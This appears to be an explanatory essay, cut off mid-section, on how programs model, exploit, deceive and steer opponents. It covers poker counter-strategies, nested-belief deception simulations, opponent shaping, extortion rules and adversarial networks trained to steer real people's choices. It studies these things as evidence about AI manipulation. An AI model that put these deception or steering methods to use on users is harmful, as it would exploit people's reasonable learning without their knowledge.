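The last two opponents have glaring weaknesses, but equilibrium play gains nothing from them and earns only about a seventh of what it could from the first.

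DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus show that a program can beat people at poker without modeling them. They are weaker evidence about exploitation, since they stayed close to equilibrium play. They also had advantages that a manipulator lacks. Poker has a complete list of legal moves and exact payoffs, and in the two-player game one side's loss is the other's gain. A program can play millions of hands against itself under the real rules. Conversation has no such rules, and a system that talked only to itself could not check what works on a person.

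### Best responses to an observed opponent

Frequentist best response extends the counting method from rock-paper-scissors to larger games. It counts the opponent's moves separately in each situation, then computes the best response to those frequencies. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling tried this in two-player limit hold'em in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). They grouped similar hands to shrink the game to 6.45 billion states. Then they watched each target program play, typically for 5 million hands, and recorded how often it folded, called or raised in each situation. Where they had no observations, they assumed it would call.

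These observed hands were most useful when the target's partner called and raised at random, because this led the target into a wide range of situations. The researchers needed considerably more hands when the target played against itself or against a program close to equilibrium.

Researchers built counter-strategies to seven programs. The most extreme result was against A60, an earlier program that was meant to exploit opponents aggressively but failed. The counter-strategy designed for A60 won 2,170 millibets per hand against it, while a near-equilibrium program won 93. (A millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet size in limit poker. Always folding loses 750 millibets per hand.) Against PsOpti4, a stronger program, the counter-strategy won 137, compared with 75 for the best earlier attempt to exploit it.

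The counter-strategies did badly against opponents they weren't designed for. Each also played the other six targets and the near-equilibrium program, and they lost 42 of these 49 pairings. The strategy that won 2,170 against A60 lost 701 to A80, a similar failed program, and 620 to the near-equilibrium program. Even the weak A60 beat all six counter-strategies designed for other opponents.

Even a slight error in the model reduced winnings. Two of the targets, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The counter-strategy for S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30% less than the 106 won by the counter-strategy for S1239.

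Modeling one player very well can make a program worse against players in general. An evaluator can therefore learn little about how a system would do against a stranger from its high score at exploiting a known opponent.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response for cases where you have a model of the opponent but don't fully trust it. You assume that before each hand, a biased coin you can't see decides how the opponent will play. With probability $p$ she has to follow the model $m$. Otherwise she plays freely and tries to beat you. You then look for an equilibrium of this modified game.

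When she plays freely, she picks whatever hurts you most. If your strategy is $a$, you then earn the value of the game minus your exploitability, $v - \varepsilon(a)$. Your overall average is

$$p \, u(a, m) + (1 - p)\left[v - \varepsilon(a)\right]$$

The restricted Nash response $a^*$ is a strategy that maximizes this quantity. With $p = 0$ it is an equilibrium strategy, and with $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model.

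For any $p$ above zero, no strategy that is equally safe or safer earns more against the model. To see why, compare $a^*$ with another strategy $a$. Since $a^*$ has the highest average,

$$p \, u(a, m) - (1 - p)\,\varepsilon(a) \;\leq\; p \, u(a^*, m) - (1 - p)\,\varepsilon(a^*)$$

If $a$ is no more exploitable than $a^*$, so that $\varepsilon(a) \leq \varepsilon(a^*)$, this can hold only if $u(a, m) \leq u(a^*, m)$. Each value of $p$ therefore gives the most exploitation possible at some level of risk.

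Take the earlier rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock half the time. Working through the formula gives three possible answers:

| Trust in the model, $p$ | Restricted Nash response | Exploitation | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

On a graph with exploitability along the bottom and exploitation up the side, these points form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Each unit of exploitation adds 2 units of exploitability at first, and 8 after the middle strategy. Johanson and colleagues found curves of the same shape in poker, where a player who starts from a full best response can become much less exploitable while giving up only a little of the gain.

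They then chose $p$ for each of the seven targets so that the exploitability of the response was about 100 millibets per hand. The first three columns of results show winnings against the target, and the last two show average winnings against all eight programs.

| Target | Near-equilibrium play | Best response | Restricted response | Best response, all programs | Restricted response, all programs |
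|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | 3 | 59 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 against the same eight opponents. The cautious, restricted responses won almost as much as possible against the S programs. Against the two weakest targets, they gave up more than 70% of the possible winnings but still won several times as much as near-equilibrium play did.

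The researchers also tested a program against unidentified opponents. They gave it four counter-strategies and let it shift toward whichever was winning most during a match of 1,000 hands. Its opponents included two programs from other developers that had not been used to build the counter-strategies. When the counter-strategies were restricted responses, it won more against these two programs than near-equilibrium play did, but when they were full best responses, it did poorly. The restricted responses presumably target weaknesses that many programs share, so they work partly as a population model.

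### How much data a model needs

The restricted Nash response needs data from many games to work well. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, modeled an overly aggressive program using between 100 and 1 million games. With fewer than 100,000, trusting the model more made the response both more exploitable and less successful against the real opponent. A million games of the opponent playing itself didn't help either, because it never reached many of the situations where the model needed data. These problems arose even though the researchers could see both players' cards in every game.

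They solved this by varying the trust from one situation to the next. In one version, trust is zero where the program has never seen the opponent act, so there it prepares for the worst. Trust then rises with each observation and reaches its maximum after ten. With this change, even with only 100 games of data, the program suffered no serious harm, but it gained very little.

Few people will ever play enough poker for such a model. The professionals who faced Libratus played about 30,000 hands each in 20 days, and at that pace one person would need nine years to play 5 million. One reason Brown and Sandholm gave for not adapting Pluribus to its opponents was that, outside small games, existing techniques needed too many samples to compete with human ability. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) still describes the effectiveness of opponent modeling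 in games with hidden information as "quite limited".

A program gains the most from exploiting opponents when some of them are very weak. Johanson and Bowling note that in two successive years of the main computer poker competition, the winners of the total-winnings event lost to some opponents but took the most from the weakest. Many of the top programs, however, exploited a weakness that their designers expected to be common, rather than learning about each opponent during play.

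### Learning from a few hands

A poker player facing a stranger already has some idea of how people play and adjusts it as she watches. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, built programs that do this with Bayes' rule. The programs start with a population model, which is a prior probability distribution over the strategies an opponent might have. To turn it into an individual model, they multiply the probability of each strategy by how well it predicted the hands so far.

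For instance, suppose half of all opponents are timid and fold to 60% of large bets, while the other half are stubborn and fold to 20%. A new opponent folds to two large bets and calls a third. A timid player does this with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, and a stubborn one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. After these three bets, the chance that she is timid has risen from 50% to 82%.

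Poker makes the calculation harder because a player who folds doesn't show her cards. The program can't determine whether she folded a hopeless hand or a decent one, so it has to add up the probabilities over all the cards she could have had.

The program must then choose a response. Southey and colleagues compared three methods:

- computing the best response to the whole distribution, which is ideal but slow
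- responding to the single most probable strategy, which can go badly if several different strategies remain likely
- drawing a strategy at random according to the current probabilities and responding to that, which also lets the program explore

All three programs played Leduc hold'em, a small game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Matches lasted 200 hands, and each program considered 1,000 strategies sampled from its prior. All three won more than equilibrium play did, and two of them reached their full winning rate within ten hands.

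The setup strongly favored the programs, because the researchers drew the opponents from the same prior that the programs used. The programs lost money against an equilibrium player, whom this prior fitted badly, but they still settled on a single strategy within 20 hands. In Texas hold'em, the Bayesian program used a prior designed by an expert but did only about as well as an older program that relied on counting.

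A program can also start by assuming that its opponent plays the equilibrium until the evidence shows otherwise. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm combine a precomputed equilibrium with the frequencies of the opponent's moves, and keep updating both the model of the opponent and the best response to it. They report that their program exploits opponents after only a few interactions.

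A system that has learned from many people might therefore need very little information about the next one. The amount it needs depends on how well its prior describes the people it will meet.

### When exploitation can be safe

A restricted Nash response limits a player's losses when the model of the opponent is wrong, but the player still takes a risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes a stricter standard, which requires a player to average at least the value of the game whatever the opponent does. Ganzfried and Sandholm worked out when a player can meet this standard and still exploit the opponent. The player may risk only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes.

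In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player can't try to exploit an opponent without risking a loss on average. Every strategy averages exactly 0 against the equilibrium strategy, so a player using the equilibrium strategy gains nothing on average from an opponent's mistakes. If she has won three rounds in a row, she was lucky, and if she now switches to always playing paper, a clever opponent can make her average negative.

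Now add a fourth move that loses 1 point to each of the other three. A player who chooses each of the usual moves a third of the time is sure to gain 1 point whenever her opponent uses the new move. She can then play paper for one round, which at worst loses 1 point, and still average at least 0 over the match. If the opponent keeps making such mistakes, she can take more risks to exploit him.

Poker offers plenty of gifts, which are mistakes that lose money to an equilibrium strategy, but they are difficult to measure. Jeary and Turrini point out that safe exploitation has worked in small games where the exact equilibrium is known, and that computing one for no-limit hold'em is out of reach. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that the old standard is too strict for large games, where a program's strategy is somewhat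 exploitable from the start. They instead ask that adapting to an opponent not make the program more exploitable than it already was.

They also warn that modeling a deceptive opponent can make a program exploitable. Someone who knows that the program is modeling her can fake a weakness, wait for the program to adjust, and then take advantage of the adjustment.

### AlphaExploitem

Murgoci and colleagues trained a neural network to learn about its opponent during a session. Their program, AlphaExploitem, adds an encoder for past hands to AlphaHoldem, an earlier poker program that treats every hand as if it were the first. One part of the encoder condenses the moves and revealed cards of each finished hand into a list of numbers, and a second part combines these lists into a description of the session so far. The designers didn't specify which habits to look for. A separate part of the network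 handles the cards and bets of the current hand.

During training, AlphaExploitem played three kinds of opponents: strong earlier versions of itself, a wider range of its past versions, and weak programs that the researchers wrote by hand to imitate familiar types of bad player. In Leduc hold'em, the "maniac" raises 95% of the time, and the "folder" folds 95% of the time when it can. The researchers used a second set of weak programs only for testing.

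They then tested the same trained network with and without its record of past hands. Masking the record removes the network's information about the individual opponent and leaves its other skills intact.

| Game and opponents | With past hands | Past hands masked | Equilibrium play | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, seen in training | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
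| Leduc, seen in training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |

*Average big blinds won per hand. The last column averages the best responses to each opponent.*

Masking cut the winnings by about half in Leduc and by 70% or more in Kuhn, which is good evidence that AlphaExploitem uses information about individual opponents to exploit them. The gain carried over to programs it had never met, most clearly in Leduc, where it won more than twice as much against them as equilibrium play did, but only 60% of what a perfectly informed player could have won.

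Without past hands, the network still did better than equilibrium play against the kinds of Leduc opponents it had trained on, probably because it had learned in training what weak players have in common. Murgoci and colleagues say it also did better against new kinds, but their own figures put it slightly below equilibrium play, at 0.52 compared with 0.53. So the network's general knowledge of weak players helped only against the kinds it had trained on, and its gains against new opponents came from using their past hands.

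In Leduc, AlphaExploitem also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player, so it had not become reckless in exploiting opponents. No people took part in any of these tests. Kuhn and Leduc are tiny games, and the researchers say their approach may be hard to scale to Texas hold'em, partly because it depends on writing suitable weak opponents by hand. Language models don't need such opponents, but they still struggled to match specialized poker programs in the results the researchers cite. Chess researchers have come closer to real players by training programs against imitations of human play.

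The weak opponents also made the task easier by keeping to one style, whereas a person who noticed that her bluffs kept failing would probably bluff less. Only one test opponent, a Kuhn poker program, changed its play during a session, and it switched between two styles every 50 hands regardless of what AlphaExploitem did.

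## When does predicting a player turn into steering one?

A poker player who notices that her opponents fold too often can profit by bluffing more. She can also try to get them to call more often. For example, she might make a hopeless bluff early in the evening, lose the pot and show everyone her cards, hoping to earn the money back later when the others remember the bluff and call her strong hands. To plan this, she has to predict both what they will do next and how her play will change theirs.

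Steering of this kind is a closer analogue of manipulation than profiting from a fixed habit, because it works by changing what the other player believes or does. Let $a$ be the player's strategy, $b$ the opponent's strategy, $\beta$ the opponent's beliefs and $V$ what the player will earn in later rounds. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, break the effect of steering into three links:

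$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial b} \cdot \frac{\partial b}{\partial \beta} \cdot \frac{\partial \beta}{\partial a}$$

The player's moves change the opponent's beliefs, those beliefs change the opponent's play, and that play changes what the player earns. If the opponent's beliefs never affect its play, the player can't steer it.

### Models inside models

To calculate these effects, an agent needs a model of the opponent's beliefs, including the opponent's beliefs about the agent itself. The interactive POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is one mathematical framework for this. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent that can't see the full state of the world assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and plans ahead. In 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi added the other agent's goals and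 beliefs to the state. Those beliefs may be about the first agent, so one agent's model can contain another's.

The nesting has to end at some level, and Alon and colleagues number the levels much as in level-k models. An agent at depth −1 has no model of other agents and only reacts. An agent at depth 0 models others as depth −1, an agent at depth 1 models others as depth 0, and so on, so no agent can represent an opponent as deep as itself.

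### Feeding an opponent false evidence

In one game that Alon and colleagues simulated, chance picks payoff table A or B, and only one of the two players knows which. For 12 rounds, the informed player picks a row and the uninformed player picks a column. They see each other's choices but learn the payoffs only at the end.

| Table and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
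| A, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| B, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| B, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

*Points the informed player wins from the uninformed player.*

Suppose chance has picked table A. The play then depends on how deeply each side models the other:

1. An informed player at depth −1 assumes that columns come up at random. Top then earns 2 on average and Bottom earns 0.67, so it plays Top.
2. An uninformed player at depth 0 expects this. It takes Top as evidence of table A and answers with Middle, which costs it nothing.
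3. An informed player at depth 1 can simulate that inference, so it plays Bottom. The uninformed player concludes that the table is B and picks Left, expecting to lose nothing. It loses 4.
4. An uninformed player at depth 2 expects the trick. It reads Bottom as a sign of table A, picks Right and wins 2. The informed player has no model of such an opponent, so it puts the surprising choice down to random error and keeps losing.

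In the simulations, the deceiver at depth 1 finished an average of 7 points ahead of its victim at depth 0. The deceiver exploited the victim's correct use of Bayes' rule. The victim's only mistake was its assumption about who was playing.

Alon and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is necessary for deception, but their definition of deception already requires the deceiver to model more deeply than the victim does. Their simulations show that deeper modeling can be enough to deceive in these games, but they can't show that deception is impossible without it.

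### A defense for the shallower player

The same researchers simulated 12 rounds of the ultimatum game, in which a sender proposes how to split 1 unit of money and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. A receiver at depth 0 considers two kinds of sender. Self-interested senders open with very low offers and raise them only after a rejection, so the receiver should reject until the offers stop rising. Random senders pick any offer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Rejecting can't influence them, so the receiver should accept any offer.

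A sender at depth 1 takes advantage of this by imitating a random sender. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a self-interested sender would be unlikely to make, then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting. With eleven possible offers, a random sender produces every series of 12 with the same probability, $(1/11)^{12}$, so a long run of low offers is as likely as any other series. Bayes' rule compares only the explanations the receiver already has, so it doesn't reveal when all of them are wrong. The deceptive senders kept 40 to 70% more than the receiver expected.

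The defense, called the ℵ-IPOMDP (aleph-IPOMDP), adds that missing warning. After every round, the receiver runs two checks on each kind of sender it can model:

- It compresses the series of offers with a standard file-compression program and compares the result with 200 simulated series. A run of identical offers compresses much better than random ones.
- It compares its total earnings with what it would have earned in simulated games against that kind of sender.

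Once a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for good. When no kinds are left, the receiver concludes that it faces an opponent it can't model and rejects every further offer. This costs both sides money, but the threat is credible because the receiver is programmed to carry it out. A deeper sender can simulate the receiver, so it knows what will trigger the rejections. In the game with the two payoff tables, the defense instead makes the player switch to the row whose worst payoff is highest.

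At one pair of settings, the defense reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The deceptive senders still imitated random ones, but they had to vary their offers instead of making only low ones. A more equal result isn't always better for the victim, though.

| Sender | Receiver without the defense | Receiver with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, will settle for keeping 0.1 | 0.1 | Up to about 0.2 |
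| Deceptive, insists on keeping at least 0.5 | 0.1 | Below 0.1 at most settings |
| Truly random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at the loosest settings, less at tighter ones |

*Approximate average earnings per round.*

Against the more demanding sender, the defense usually just ended the game early and lowered both sides' payoffs. It also had a high chance of wrongly cutting off a random sender by the end of the game, ranging from somewhat below 50% at the loosest settings to nearly 100% at the tightest. The receiver gained at most about 0.1 per round against one kind of deceiver and lost at least that much when the sender was harmless. So the defense is worthwhile only if deceivers are fairly common, or if the threat of it deters them altogether.

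### When deeper modeling backfires

A player can also respond to deception by modeling the deceiver. Alon describes a simulated market in which a buyer misleads the seller about its preferences by showing interest in the item it likes less. A seller that models this ploy learns to ignore the buyer's behavior, which protects the seller but also means it loses any honest evidence that behavior provides.

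In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) gave the receiver in the ultimatum game a mentalizing depth of 2. This receiver saw through deceptive senders at depth 1 and earned more from them by acting as if it had higher demands. But it needed five rounds on average to recognize a truly random sender, compared with two for a receiver at depth 0, because random offers could have come from a deceptive sender in disguise.

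The receiver did worst against the simple self-interested senders. Their low opening offers didn't fit its model of a cunning sender, so it classified these senders as random and accepted most of their offers. They raise their offers only after a rejection, so the receiver never saw the evidence that would have corrected its mistake. A receiver at depth 0 would have rejected the low offers and soon received better ones.

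Modeling an opponent more deeply therefore helps only when the depth suits that opponent, as in the level-k model. An agent that allowed for opponents who reason at different depths, as in the cognitive hierarchy model, might avoid a mismatch. The researchers suggest that similar overinterpretation could contribute to paranoia in people, but they tested this only in simulations.

All of these deceivers and victims were programs, but there is some evidence that people use nested models too. In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) fitted models with limited nesting to people's choices in a cooperative hunting game, and showed that those choices can reveal whether players make inferences about each other. This doesn't show that a deeper modeler could deceive those people as easily as it deceives a program whose every inference it can simulate.

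### Steering how another player learns

Opponent shaping means choosing moves for their effect on how another player learns or adapts. Researchers mostly study it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3.

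Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the numbers that determine the two players' strategies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their long-run earnings. A naive learner treats the other player as fixed and repeatedly adjusts its own strategy in whichever direction raises its earnings:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Two naive learners usually end up defecting all the time, because defecting always scores higher against an opponent who won't react.

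The method of Foerster and colleagues, known as LOLA, looks one step ahead. It assumes that the other player is about to take a naive step of its own, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$, and estimates its earnings after that step:

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$$

The other player's step depends on $\theta_1$, so LOLA can influence it. Taking this into account adds a second term to the update:

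$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \alpha\eta \left(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ measures how a change in LOLA's strategy would redirect the other player's learning, and $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how a change in the other player's strategy would affect LOLA's payoff. For instance, if LOLA starts to answer cooperation with cooperation, the other player's next learning step will move it toward cooperating more, which benefits LOLA.

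Two LOLA learners usually arrived at tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) describes a program, M-FOS, trained by trial and error over many rounds of an opponent's learning, without a formula for how the opponent learns. M-FOS played tit-for-tat against a naive learner until the learner cooperated enough, and then exploited it.

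| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |

*Average earnings per round.*

LOLA earned more than the naive learner it steered, but that learner still earned more than it would have against another naive learner. M-FOS steered its opponent to a score of −2.14, lower than the opponent could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Yet two M-FOS programs that trained against each other learned to cooperate. The same method can therefore lead to cooperation or exploitation, depending on whether the other player can also steer.

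These programs needed different amounts of information, and LOLA steered less effectively when its opponent model was worse. Foerster and colleagues gave LOLA direct access to the other player's strategy, then tested a version that had to estimate it from observed moves. In the game, two players collect colored coins, and taking a coin of the other player's color makes that player lose 2 points. LOLA players took their own color about 80% of the time with direct access, but only about 60% with an estimated model, not far above the 50% expected if they ignored color.

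M-FOS doesn't model how its opponent learns, although in the prisoner's dilemma it did see the opponent's full strategy. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that information in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Their program, DUOS, uses only its own payoffs and the moves it observes. It led a naive learner to cooperate and then exploited that learner, but it cooperated with copies of itself. That cooperation is to be expected, because each copy was credited with the average of both scores when DUOS trained against itself. DUOS also tallies how often its opponent makes each move in each situation, so it has at least a crude opponent model.

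None of these programs played against people, although other researchers have trained adversaries on human choices. Naive learners are also unusually easy to steer, because they follow a simple rule for thousands of rounds without modeling why their partner's behavior has changed.

### Extortion by a fixed rule

A player can even steer a learner without updating any model during the game. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force an unequal split of the gains, whatever the other does. They used payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

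In one of their examples, the extortioner looks only at the last round and cooperates with these probabilities:

- 11/13 if both players cooperated
- 1/2 if she cooperated and her partner defected
- 7/26 if she defected and her partner cooperated
- 0 if both defected

If $s_X$ is her average score and $s_Y$ her partner's, this rule guarantees that in the long run

$$s_X - 1 = 3(s_Y - 1)$$

Her gain over mutual defection is always three times his. The proof writes this relation between their scores as a determinant, and she alone controls one of its columns. Her four probabilities make that column proportional to another, so the determinant is zero and the relation holds.

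To see how it works, suppose her partner always cooperates, and let $x$ be the share of rounds in which she does too. In the long run,

$$x = \tfrac{11}{13}x + \tfrac{7}{26}(1 - x)$$

which gives $x = 7/11$. She scores 3 in seven rounds out of eleven and 5 in the other four, an average of 3.73. Her partner scores 3 in the seven rounds and 0 in the four, an average of 1.91. The same calculation works for other partners:

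| Partner's strategy | Extortioner's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperates half the time at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

Her partner does best for himself by always cooperating, which also gives her the most. Press and Dyson also proved that remembering more of the game doesn't help him. In every simulation they ran, a partner who improved his score in small steps ended up cooperating fully, but they didn't prove that this always happens.

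The extortioner needs no information about her partner beyond his last move. If he merely adapts to raise his own score, Press and Dyson say, she can leave the rule running unattended. This counts against the claim that a player has to model someone in detail to steer and exploit them. Her rule does rely on a very simple model of partners in general, that they will adapt to earn more. It also works through open pressure, without hiding anything or impairing her partner's judgment, so it is only a partial counterexample for manipulation. M-FOS also learned a strategy close to this kind of extortion when it played against an opponent that always found the best response. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the result surprised the researchers and that nobody had given the program the idea.

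A partner who does model the extortioner can instead defect, hurting them both, in the hope that she will offer fairer terms. Press and Dyson compare this to rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game. *Outlearning extortioners* examines "unbending" strategies that resist extortion and can lead to fairer play. But refusing achieves nothing if she has stopped revising her strategy.

Extortion is the only form of steering described here that researchers have tried on people. *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness* notes earlier work in which computer extortioners subdued human players but earned less because people punished them. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than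 half of those extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Knowing that the partner was a computer may have mattered because people saw little point in punishing a program that would keep extorting them anyway.

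## Have machines exploited real people by modeling how they choose?

The extortioner's rule comes from a mathematical proof and stays the same whoever the partner is. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan instead trained a program to steer people, using records of how other people had played. They then tested it on 660 people online.

Their method has three stages:

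1. A small recurrent neural network learns to predict what people do in a simple task. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, so its predictions depend on a person's earlier choices and rewards.
2. A second program, the adversary, runs the task for this network instead of for people. By trial and error, it learns which rewards or images push the network toward a behavior that the researchers have picked. The network itself no longer changes.
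3. The adversary runs the task for new people.

The first stage adjusts the network's parameters $\Theta$ to minimize

$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi^n_t(a^n_t)$$

where $\pi^n_t(a^n_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to the choice person $n$ actually made in round $t$. This rewards prediction and nothing else. Only the second stage turns the predictions into a way of influencing anyone, and it can take hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than anyone could run with live participants.

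The network is a population model, because its parameters were learned from other people's play. But in two of the three tasks, it also updates its summary with the new person's choices. The adversary receives this summary before each decision, so it can respond to what that person has just done.

### Two squares, a space bar and a trust game

In the first task, a person chooses between two squares 100 times. After each choice she sees a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will carry a reward. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole task, and it tries to make her favor one square, the target.

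It mainly works by placing rewards on the other square when she is unlikely to pick it. If the network predicts a 90% chance that she will pick the target, she has only a 10% chance of finding a reward on the other square. If all 25 of that square's rewards came at such moments, she would find two or three. In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target several times in a row, then used up the other square's rewards while the simulated player was favoring the target. It also exploited players who tended to alternate, who usually went back to the target after an unrewarded visit to the other square. The adversary put a reward on the other square just as they left it.

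The second task tests whether people can hold back a response. Over 350 rounds, a person presses the space bar when she sees one shape and does nothing when she sees another, which appears in 10% of rounds. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shape, and it had no information about the person's responses. It placed more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes, but it didn't bunch them together, which would have put people on their guard.

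The third task is a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and chooses how much to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee chooses how much to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible. It began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. Another version tried to make both sides' earnings equal.

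| Task | People in the training data | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | People chose the target 70% of the time |
| Holding back a response | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came in random order |
| Trust game, maximum earnings | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than a trustee that repaid at random |
| Trust game, equal earnings | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayments |

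All four effects were statistically significant. The first is the most impressive, because both squares carried the same number of rewards, so a person with no reason to prefer either would choose each half the time. The trust game is weaker evidence for modeling. A trustee that repays at random gives back half of what it receives on average, even in the last round, when generosity can no longer earn it anything. A simple hand-written rule might also have beaten the random trustee, but the experiment didn't include one.

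In the two-squares task, Dezfouli and colleagues also tested an adversary trained on the wrong model. They trained it against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, which it steered to the target 73% of the time. Against the network that imitated people, it succeeded only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on that network. Its gain over 50% was therefore less than a third as large. This is good evidence that the original adversary's success came from modeling how people in particular learn, although the researchers tested the mismatch only in simulation.

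Real people were somewhat harder to steer than the network, at 70% compared with 76%. One possible reason is that the people tested differed from those in the training data. Another is that the network learned from ordinary play, so it predicts less well in the unusual situations the adversary creates. An adversary that searches hard for weaknesses may find some that exist only in its model.

The first task comes close to manipulation as well as exploitation, since the adversary changed people's preferences by means they couldn't see. But like the simulated deceivers that fed their victims false evidence, the adversary took advantage of a reasonable way of learning. It makes sense to favor the square that has been giving rewards when you can't see what the other one would have given. The stakes were also tiny, at 40 cents plus a cent for each reward.

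### Who is easy to steer?

In *Attractor Inversion*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, George, Iyer and colleagues examined how such adversaries work in the two-squares and space-bar tasks. They used networks with only four internal units, small enough to map completely. For each network, they looked for fixed points, the preferences it settles into if the same thing keeps happening.

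With ordinary rewards, the fixed point after repeated unrewarded choices was −0.24 in log-odds, or a 44% chance of choosing one of the squares. Under the adversary, it was 1.11, or 75%. The researchers conclude that the adversary changes how people respond to rewards in general, rather than nudging them one choice at a time.

They also report that a person's fixed point before the manipulation predicted how susceptible that person would be, with a correlation of −0.60. The roughly 36% of people who resisted had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. If susceptibility means the distance a person's preference moved, some of this correlation is automatic, because people who start further from the end point have further to go. Still, the finding suggests that an adversary could use models of individuals to choose whom to target. George and colleagues propose using the same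 model defensively, by fitting a small network to each user's activity and flagging unusual drift.

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar and colleagues (2026) later studied adversaries in a more social setting. An AI system attacked small teams of people, using models of how the members decide whose advice to follow.

### Why perfect opponents are the wrong model in a lost position

There is much more evidence from chess games in which a program starts without one of its pieces. Nearly all chess engines assume that the opponent will find the best reply, according to *Giraffe* (2015), a description of one such engine. This is safe in an even game because it leads toward equilibrium play. But when the engine is a knight down, every move loses against perfect replies. The engine then tends to pick the move that loses most slowly, even if another would give a human opponent more chances to make a mistake.

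Let $V(m, r)$ be the engine's chance of winning after its move $m$ and the reply $r$, and let $q(r \mid m)$ be the probability that the opponent chooses that reply. The two ways to value a move are

$$V_{\text{perfect}}(m) = \min_r V(m, r), \qquad V_{\text{model}}(m) = \sum_r q(r \mid m)\, V(m, r)$$

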